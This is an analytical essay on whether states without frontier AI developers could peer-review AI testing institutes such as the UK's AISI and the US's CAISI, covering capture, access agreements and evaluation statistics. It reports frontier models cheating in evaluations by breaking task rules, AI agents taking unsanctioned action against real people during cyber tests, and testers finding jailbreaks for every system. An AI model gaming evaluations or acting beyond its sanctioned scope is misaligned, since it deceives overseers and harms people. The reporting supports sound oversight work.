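# Reviewing AI safety institutes: can states without frontier AI developers check those of states that have them?

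## AI safety institutes and the idea of states reviewing them

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches the risks they pose. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and within a year Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and the European Union had set up or announced similar bodies. The institutes work mainly with frontier developers, the companies that build AI models among the most capable at the time. Governments wanted their own technical staff to examine these models, ideally before public release.

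*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reported that some analysts already doubted whether institutes with such close ties to industry could stay impartial. One proposed check is review by officials from other states. But most states have never had to deal with a frontier developer at home, and it is not obvious that their officials could review an institute well.

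### From receiving a model to reporting a result

Before an institute can evaluate a model, it needs an agreement that gives it access. Permission to test a model before its release is usually called pre-deployment access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has this access under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*; in October 2026 it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

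The staff then decide what they want to know. In AISI's early rounds, according to Araujo and colleagues, the testers asked whether a model could help with cyberattacks, whether it could supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, whether it could act on its own in ways that people would struggle to control, and whether users could get round its safeguards (jailbreaking). The testers turn each question into a set of tasks, run the model on them and score the outputs. AISI does this with Inspect, a free software framework it built. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes also use Inspect.

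The scores are less reliable than they look. When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly or given it too few tools. Drawing out a model's best performance, which testers call capability elicitation, has no fixed method. Results also depend on the scoring rules and the settings under which the model generates its answers, so two competent teams can test the same model and get different scores. AI agents, systems that carry out many steps without human prompting, are even harder to test. In Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking went through can miss a serious mistake along the way. He said no standard process yet exists for testing how safely agents act in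 the real world. Anyone reviewing an institute would therefore have no settled standard for judging its agent tests.

AISI's staff also attack safeguards. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time staff needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. They still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

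Institutes report their results to developers, ministers and the public. Developers learn about weaknesses so that they can fix them before many people use the model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in this way. Ministers normally get advice in private, though in November 2026 AISI published a letter it had written to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. The public gets summaries such as AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which makes no policy recommendations. Institutes withhold some details because test questions about biological weapons are themselves dangerous, and a published jailbreak would show people how to bypass a model's safeguards.

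CAISI has published less. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with openly published parameters. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists the evaluation on its website. By August, according to the Associated Press, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. NIST has since announced the center's guidance for developers on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, but this guidance does not show outsiders how particular models performed.

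### What an institute cannot do

AISI has no legal power to make a developer share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute relies on the companies' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. In September 2026, AISI temporarily lost early access to some new models.

The same holds for CAISI, although the evidence is piecemeal. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for testing frontier models before release, but it expressly states that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026). Developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days of early access, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI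 published a paper asking for mandatory testing by CAISI, which suggests that CAISI could not already require it. Later that month, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until such a bill passes, CAISI rests on executive decisions and on contracts that companies sign voluntarily.

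The US government has the power to restrict the release of AI models, but CAISI does not. Earlier in 2026 the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, does much of the same technical work as CAISI and is also a regulator with enforcement powers.

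### AISI and CAISI

The British government announced a taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and refocused it on national security and crime. His department said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The department also announced there an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of a ministry rather than an arm's-length body.

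CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, also in November 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from its name and gave the center a more commercial brief, as Investing News Network described in *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. A slide NIST presented in March 2026 lists among its focus areas the adoption of AI across the US economy and an international environment that favors American AI.

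Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By mid-October 2026, the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. All three names refer to the same body, and CAISI is the most convenient.

CAISI has considerably fewer resources than AISI. It receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, so AISI's would be roughly $80 million. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff at the American institute and dozens of researchers at the British one in 2024, but those figures are out of date, and CAISI has had departures since.

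The center's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST to fill in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, CNA reported a White House official's explanation that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and that the center's leadership needed to be closer to where decisions on AI were made.

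### The Network

AISI and CAISI both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). It has ten members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. Their institutes and offices launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members adopted the present name and the UK became Network Coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. By then, AISI and CAISI had also dropped "Safety" from their names.

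The Network mainly works on shared testing methods. In 2026 its members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guidance, which the AI Security Institute summarised in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, keep results comparable between testers, elicit a model's capabilities, keep logs and find faults in a test. Individual members have written on narrower problems. The French institute's advice for testers with little time, computing power and access, which is also sensible for a small reviewing state, is to settle first what decision the result will inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only where they pick up a signal.

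None of this amounts to members reviewing one another. The founding mission statement, published by the Government of Canada as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), sets out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The closest the members came to opening their own work to inspection was in testing, where their plan "may include" joint exercises and sharing results from domestic evaluations, "as appropriate". Each of the other three areas carries a similar qualifier. Neither the announcement of December 2025 nor AISI's account of the Seoul meeting provides for one member to examine another. The members wrote the guidance for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test models independently of the companies that built them. A reviewer might well use it as a standard for assessing an institute,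 but it gives nobody the right to carry out a review.

A more recent British offer does not fill the gap either. At the end of November 2026, Burnham said he was opening up AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Under that offer, AISI would help other governments with frontier models, but the offer does not invite them to inspect AISI.

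### Capture and peer review

A public body is captured when it serves the interests of the industry it oversees instead of the public's. This can happen without bribery. An institute that depends on voluntary access has a reason not to upset the companies that grant it, and staff who come from industry may bring its assumptions with them. Since AISI and CAISI issue no licences and impose no fines, capture would be hard to spot from outside. An institute might skip a test, or soften a finding before publishing it.

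Some critics of CAISI's new reporting line fear something close to capture, that officials could alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. A reporting line to the White House is political control rather than capture, though one could lead to the other. But Araujo and colleagues thought that being inside government had probably made the institutes less prone to capture than an industry-led body would be. AISI's letter to Burnham, quoted in The Straits Times article *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, also warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. A captured institute would be unlikely to volunteer that, but the head of Anthropic had been calling for a slower pace since September, so the letter is weaker evidence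 of independence than it first seems.

In peer review between states, officials or experts from other states examine one state's public body against agreed criteria. This could help remedy capture because the reviewers are outside the country's domestic politics. A national institute's own ministers and legislators would ordinarily check it, but they may want the companies it tests to invest and hire at home. A visiting official answers to a different government, so she can ask why the institute dropped a test without putting her own minister's industrial policy at risk. The agreed criteria are meant to stop her from simply applying her own government's preferences. She may still have a conflict of interest, however, because her government may be courting the same developers for investment or for access to their models.

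This kind of independence is also the only qualification that a state without frontier developers has from the start. Whether it could acquire the others depends on four questions. Could it find people with enough expertise to tell a sound evaluation from a weak one? Would they get access to the models and records they needed? Would the state have standing, meaning a recognised ground for asking to review another state's institute and expecting an answer? And would the United States and the United Kingdom consent?

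## Which states are hosts, and whether hosting makes capture more likely

A frontier developer can have its head office in one country, many of its researchers in another and its owner in a third. More than one state can therefore be said to have the same developer, and whoever organises a review has to decide which of them counts. There are at least three ways to decide, and they sometimes give different answers.

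### Three tests of a host state

The simplest test of whether a state is a host is whether a developer has its headquarters there. The developer's executives meet ministers there, and local politicians would notice if it left. The test works well for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which are American companies with head offices in the United States, but less well for a subsidiary, whose head office may be far from the people who control it.

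A second test is where developers build their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), using a list of "notable" models maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, counts 50 models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea and one each from the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Hong Kong. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Epoch AI includes a model if it advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or drew many citations, so a notable model is not necessarily a frontier model. The list also assigns a model to every country where an author of its paper has an institutional affiliation, so some models count twice. The computers that developers use may be in a different country. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country.

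The third test is which government can order the developer to withhold a model. Most governments could ban a product on their own territory, so the stricter test is whether a government can keep the model from people in other countries. The US did this in June 2026, when export controls barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the company's latest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched off both models for its customers, as Gold reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold new models from British testers, a US official said this was "Because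 they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

This third test matters most for a review, because a reviewer needs the consent of any government that can forbid access to the model. The location of a company's headquarters may matter more for capture, because a government's interest in a company depends on jobs, investment and political contacts, which export law does not determine.

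The table applies the tests to the Network's ten members and to China.

| State | Developer with headquarters there | Notable models, 2025 | Can it keep a frontier model from other countries? | Host? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta | 50 | Yes; it did so in June 2026 | Yes |
| China | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | 30 | Probably, until the developer publishes the parameters | Yes |
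| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind, a US-owned company | 1 | No statutory power | Disputed |
| South Korea | LG AI Research, below the frontier | 5 | Has no frontier model to withhold | No |
| France | Mistral, below the frontier | 1 | Has no frontier model to withhold | No |
| Canada | Cohere, below the frontier | 1 | Has no frontier model to withhold | No |
| European Union | Mistral, through France | 1, through France | No; it regulates models on its own market | No |
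| Japan, Singapore, Australia, Kenya | None at the frontier | None listed | Has no frontier model to withhold | No |

China is a host by any reasonable definition. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). But China is not a member of the Network, so a scheme for members to review host states' institutes would cover only CAISI and, arguably, AISI.

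### The United Kingdom

Google DeepMind has its head office in London and builds some of the world's most capable models, but Google's American parent company owns it, so the UK passes the headquarters test only if a subsidiary counts. The AI Index counts DeepMind's research as Google's. In October 2026, the Indian Express described Britain as "not home to any major AI developers", which is defensible only if DeepMind is considered part of an American developer.

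The count of models is weak evidence for this view. Britain has one model on the 2025 list and Google has 12, so at most one of Google's is counted as British. We can infer very little from this about how much DeepMind's London staff contributed to Gemini, Google's main family of models, because authors' affiliations are a poor guide to how a large company divides its work.

The UK fails the third test for now. A House of Commons committee found that the country lacks powers to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment. If Parliament created one, the UK could presumably give orders to DeepMind's staff in London and would have a much stronger claim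 to be a host. It would still have little power over a model that OpenAI trained in America, beyond keeping it off the British market.

British ministers mostly talk as if their country were not a host. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in October that much of the technology that would shape national security "is being developed outside this country" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" between other nations (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*), and a broker should not be a party to the deal. Even DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has called for a US-led global testing framework (ITPro, *Reports: UK could consider regulation*). AISI's latest evaluations followed work with the US government and developers (Tech.eu, *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs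 to ramp up safety*, 2026).

Whether the UK counts as a host decides whether British officials would review or be reviewed. If it does not, AISI would be the obvious body to review CAISI. A non-host state could then clearly do the job, but only because the UK has what Mint's *AI oversight* called the world's best-funded testing agency, which does not help Kenya or Singapore. AISI would also go unreviewed, although it tests the same models as CAISI on the same voluntary terms.

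If the UK counts as a host, both AISI and CAISI are reviewed, and the Network's other eight members supply the reviewers. A British official who examined CAISI would be suspected of going easy on it because American officials might examine AISI next.

It may be better to decide whether a state is a host separately for each developer. The UK would be a host for Google DeepMind but not for OpenAI or Anthropic, so a British official could examine how CAISI tested an OpenAI model but would step aside when the subject was Gemini. This fits the facts better than giving each state a single label, but it only works for the parts of a review that concern particular models. Nobody could divide CAISI's budget or hiring rules by company.

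### States with developers below the frontier

Officials in France, Canada and South Korea are not neutral either, even though those states are not hosts. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere compete with the American companies for customers. A French reviewer who found that CAISI had been lenient with OpenAI would be helping Mistral, whether or not she meant to, and CAISI could use this to dismiss an accurate finding.

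A company without a frontier model can still influence its government. Two experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) independently raised the case of Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry. After co-founding Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from regulatory requirements. Mistral is also the EU's best-known developer, so the EU has the same conflict of interest as France. Australia and Kenya have no comparable company to protect, though they may still want investment from American developers.

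### How hosting could lead to capture

The case for reviewing hosts in particular assumes that hosting makes capture more likely. The most direct reason to believe this is that hosts have more investment to lose. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, $218 billion of it in California, against $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web (2026). A finding that delays a major release threatens some of that investment, and the staff of a government institute know that their superiors care about it. The British government also has public money at stake. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that it was putting £500 million directly into UK AI firms through a sovereign AI fund (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). However, AISI does not test the models of most of those firms, so the fund gives ministers a reason to favour the industry in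 general but not to protect OpenAI in particular.

The export controls of June 2026 are evidence against capture. A partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had told the US government about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The government responded with an order that led one of the country's leading AI companies to withdraw its best products for weeks. A government that simply served its AI companies would not have done this. But the order concerned national security and foreign users, and a government that is strict about those can still be lax about other risks.

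People also move between government and the companies. Matt Clifford chaired ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, when he accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic. The government reportedly agreed at first that he could do both jobs, and Anthropic said he would recuse himself from any ARIA business that concerned the company. He resigned from ARIA within days. The chair of the Business and Trade Committee asked the responsible minister, in the letter *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), what conflict-of-interest assessment the department had made before approving the arrangement. The case shows that a British official can leave for an AI company with headquarters in San Francisco, though ARIA is separate from AISI and the case is not evidence that anyone softened a test.

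Companies also lobby governments that don't host them, if those governments are writing the rules. Industry employed 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In Brussels, 77% of the registered meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI that year were with industry. The EU has no frontier developer, but it was preparing a law on AI at the time.

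Political closeness is harder to measure. Executives from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were due at the White House in August 2026 to discuss safeguards, and King Charles has met the heads of the leading AI companies. Such meetings may do no harm, but one person interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought elected officials sometimes copy executives' views because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Politicians in non-host states may want that closeness even more, since executives visit less often.

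So most of these routes to capture exist in any country that matters to the companies. Only the economic stake clearly grows with hosting.

### What the study of capture found

Wei and colleagues have produced the most detailed evidence on how AI companies influence policy, and it comes from a host state. They define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, neither failed lobbying nor a bad policy that industry did not influence counts as capture.

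Wei conducted 17 online interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and people from American, European and British civil society. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time. Two of his co-authors then coded the transcripts independently.

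Interviewees identified agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss and which risks they take seriously, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They identified advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews and influence over academics in ten. In nine, they identified information management, in which a company withholds facts or releases only flattering ones. They pointed to the high status of executives and engineers among officials in seven interviews, and to influence over the media in seven. Most interviewees worried that companies would get weak rules or none, not that they would use strict rules to shut out competitors.

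Even so, most of the interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. The paper warns against concluding that it was, partly because people disagree about what the public interest is. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. A reviewer who wanted to call an institute captured would first have to say which of those goals it had failed to serve.

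The numbers are uncertain because the sample was small and not random, and because people who have just read a list of channels are likely to recognise several of them. The study covers only American policy, mostly lawmaking, at a time when the US institute was a few months old. It has no comparison group of non-host states, so it cannot show that hosting makes capture more likely.

It is still useful for thinking about institutes, because the two channels that involve information apply almost directly to testing. A developer sets part of an institute's agenda by deciding which model to send and when, and manages information by deciding which technical details to include. One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, compared arguing with AI companies over technical detail to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military will always know better. AISI's staff are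 far better equipped for that argument than a congressional office, but they too get much of their information from the company they are testing.

### Dependence on access

This suggests that capture may instead result from an institute's dependence on voluntary access to models, wherever the developer has its headquarters. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) notes that concerns about capture are especially difficult to resolve because institutes need good relationships with AI companies to test their models at all. A developer would not need to threaten anyone, because staff would know that a harsh report might lose them access to the next model. Without new models to test, an institute soon has little to tell its ministers.

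The UK's agreements with developers are the best place to look for such dependence. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that these include agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Narayan said in August 2026 that the UK was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. The practice goes back to the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, which led to an agreement that developers would submit new models to the institute. Wired-Gov reported that in 2024 a Commons committee asked the next government to publicly name any developer that failed to do so.

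Ministers have been less open about testing. After Google DeepMind gave AISI early access to Gemini 3, a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied in January 2026 that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Even a completely rigorous institute would need these agreements, so they are not evidence of capture, but they do show that AISI gets most of its material from companies that can stop supplying it. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before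 and that one missing model might reflect a single decision. Ministers have not publicly explained the terms that are more important to a reviewer, including whether a developer sees AISI's findings before publication, whether it can ask for cuts, and what happens to access after a damaging report.

AISI's behaviour offers evidence both for and against capture. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1, which was awkward for both Anthropic and the government. In the same letter he credited AISI's "trusted relationships" for the access it still had. The ministry that houses AISI also has an agreement with Anthropic on economic growth, so it wants help with growth from a company that it is supposed to examine through AISI. It has these competing interests even though Anthropic is not a British company.

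Non-host states are more exposed to this problem. Australia's institute copies Britain's voluntary approach, but it has neither AISI's budget nor its long record with the companies. Access can also depend on the host's government. When the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* in July 2026, its chair, Chi Onwurah, warned that without its own capabilities in critical areas Britain risked having access "cut off at the whim of its partners", according to Computer Weekly. An Australian official who reviewed CAISI would be judging an agency of the government that can block Australia's access to the next model, and asking awkward questions about companies whose cooperation her own institute needs. She might well be more lenient than an official from a state that has no access and expects none, though officials from such a state would have the least experience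 of frontier models.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro fits both explanations, hosting and dependence on developers' goodwill. CAISI had no national interest in sparing a Chinese developer, and because the model was openly published, CAISI needed no permission to test it and had no future access to lose. A better test would be to compare reports by CAISI, AISI and the EU's AI Office on the same OpenAI model. CAISI and AISI both depend on goodwill, but only CAISI's government hosts OpenAI. The AI Office has legal powers and no frontier developer at home. If CAISI's report alone were lenient, hosting would be the likelier cause, and if AISI's were lenient too, dependence would be. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the companies have lobbied Brussels so heavily that the AI Office may not be a neutral benchmark.

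## What a review would examine: the institute, its methods or its results

A reviewer who suspects that an institute has gone easy on a developer could read the institute's contracts and rules, check how its staff test models, or repeat the tests herself. Each needs different skills and permissions, so a state that cannot do one may still be able to do another.

### Three depths of review

A governance review examines the institute as an organisation. The reviewer reads its agreements with developers and its rules on conflicts of interest. She finds out who decides what to publish, and whether a developer sees a report beforehand and can ask for changes. At CAISI she would probably start with the agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the center had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary, according to NIST's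 *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Comparing the old and new versions of those partnerships would show whether the developers had gained any say over what CAISI tests or publishes.

A methods review examines how the staff chose their tests, how many times they ran each one, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities and how they handled the statistics. These choices can change a result a great deal. AISI, for example, estimates the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare models over time. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this limit understates what the models can do. Without it, the latest models succeed so often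 that AISI cannot calculate an estimate. AISI disclosed its limit, but an institute that wanted a model to look weaker could set a low limit and not disclose it.

In the most thorough kind of review, the reviewer's own team reruns the tests on the same model and compares the results.

| Depth | Expertise | Access | Consent | Effect of having no frontier developer at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Auditors, lawyers, people who know how public bodies work | Contracts, declarations of interest, draft reports, interviews with staff | Host government; probably developers too, for confidential terms | Small |
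| Methods | People who have run evaluations, and a statistician | Published reports at first, then test plans, code, settings and transcripts | None for published reports; host government for the rest | Moderate |
| Rerun | A team that can test dangerous capabilities securely | The same version of the model, often with safeguards off, and the institute's private tasks | Host government, institute and developer | Large |

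The lack of a domestic developer matters least for a governance review. Most countries have a national audit office that already examines public bodies for conflicts of interest, and its staff would not need to work with a model. They would need to learn what a testing agreement normally contains, but they could do that in weeks.

A methods review is harder, because a reviewer who has never run an evaluation may not notice a weak one. Testers can get much of the practice they need on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so experience with a domestic developer is useful but not essential. Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle, at least in the United States. CAISI tests models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). A foreign official might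 therefore need a security clearance to read the records. By May 2026 the center had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. A reviewer who relied on its published reports would miss most of that work.

A state without a frontier developer is most disadvantaged when it tries to rerun an institute's tests. Having one would help less than it seems, because it would provide people who know how to test such models but no right to another country's models. Google DeepMind's presence in London, for example, gives Britain no claim on OpenAI's models.

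Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers cannot refuse access. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. A team in Singapore could repeat the assessment if the two institutes shared their tasks. That would be a reasonable check on their competence but, as with CAISI's test of DeepSeek, a poor check for capture.

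Reruns can also be dangerous. In 2026 AISI compared two simulated networks by running seven models on them 122 times. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. During that work, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A host government could therefore reasonably refuse to let a less experienced team repeat such a test.

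### Three successes in ten, then six

One of AISI's best-known results shows what each kind of review could find out. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control, that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

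The rise from 3 successes in ten attempts to 6 in ten a month later could be due to chance, because a model with a fixed success rate will do better in some sets of ten than in others. An exact 95% binomial interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit a result reasonably well. For 3 out of 10, the lower end is about 7%, the rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is about 65%, the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The same calculation for 6 out of 10 gives an interval from about 26% to 88%.

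Any rate between 26% and 65% therefore fits both results. But intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, and Fisher's exact test is a more direct check. If both versions had the same success rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, so the 20 attempts are weak evidence of an improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would have needed between 40 and 50 attempts with each version. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, that could mean four or five billion tokens for each version.

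The choice of interval matters with samples this small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several methods on simulated datasets with 3, 10, 30 and 100 results. The usual textbook interval, which relies on the central limit theorem, was unreliable for small samples, while the Bayesian credible interval and the Wilson interval remained reliable. The Wilson intervals for AISI's two results are about 11–60% and 31–83%, which are slightly narrower than the exact intervals but still overlap widely.

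The newer version also finished AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never finished it, so this is further evidence that the newer one was better. The average number of steps completed would help too, because it distinguishes an attempt that failed at step 31 from one that failed at step 3. But all these intervals cover only chance variation between repeated attempts at the same task, not how the model would do on a different network.

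The table lists questions that a reviewer might ask about the two results.

| Question | Where she would find the answer |
|---|---|
| How many attempts did the model get, and with what budget? | Published report: ten, with up to 100 million tokens each |
| Did the network have active defenders? | Published report: no |
| Do the completed attacks alone show that the newer version is better? | Published reports: no |
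| Did AISI make other attempts and leave them out? | Internal records |
| Did it choose the number of attempts in advance? | Internal records |
| Did prompts, tools or settings change between April and May? | Internal records |
| Did the model cheat in any successful attempt? | Internal records, mainly transcripts |
| Did Anthropic see a draft or ask for changes? | Internal records |
| Would another team get a similar success rate? | Rerun |
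| Would better prompts or tools raise it? | Rerun |
| Does the version that Anthropic released perform like the one AISI tested? | Rerun |

The question about cheating is serious. AISI says a model cheats when it breaks the rules of a task or goes outside its scope, for instance by searching the internet for the solution. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked had tried this at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures, because AISI's automated monitor may miss cases. The institute says that its staff read transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes and that, as far as they know, no cheating has inflated a published result. This may well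 be true, but outsiders cannot confirm it without the transcripts. With only three successes, finding that one involved cheating would cut the reported success rate by a third.

A reviewer could answer most of the questions about capture from AISI's files, without running the model. She would learn little from rerunning a test unless she ran it many times. If her team repeated the May test and the model succeeded in one of ten attempts instead of six, the difference would still fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.057, Fisher's test). She would also need the exact version of the model that AISI used, which only Anthropic could supply.

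### The Network's principles as a yardstick

The Network has published the closest thing to agreed criteria for a methods review. In February 2026 its members listed eight areas of consensus, which the UK institute set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Evaluators should test a model at its best or in normal use, depending on the purpose, and check the quality of their results even when money is short. Their reports should describe each evaluation separately, make the main findings easy to understand and include estimates of uncertainty. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures.

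*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance that members of the Network (NAAIMES) completed in July, is detailed enough to use as a checklist. It says staff should adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report scores from another set that they have not looked at. They should also keep their logs and record the model's version, its settings and whether its safeguards were on. A reviewer with the files could check all of this.

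A reviewer could begin without the institute's files. AISI's April report on Mythos Preview gives no uncertainty interval for its result of 3 successes in 10 attempts, although the Network had called uncertainty estimates critical two months earlier. AISI did show the range of steps completed across attempts and acknowledged that the test had no defenders, so the omission looks like an oversight rather than a favour to Anthropic. The institutes know how to present uncertainty, since AISI and CAISI, then called US AISI, included a section on it in their joint report on OpenAI's o1 model (US AISI, 2024).

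AISI and CAISI would struggle to reject these criteria because they helped to write them. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the consensus reflects many of CAISI's efforts. But a standard that the institutes under review helped to write may leave out whatever they would rather not do. In the same publication, NIST wrote that CAISI would use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests". Non-host members also contributed to the text. Australia's institute, for example, contributed to the July guidance, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

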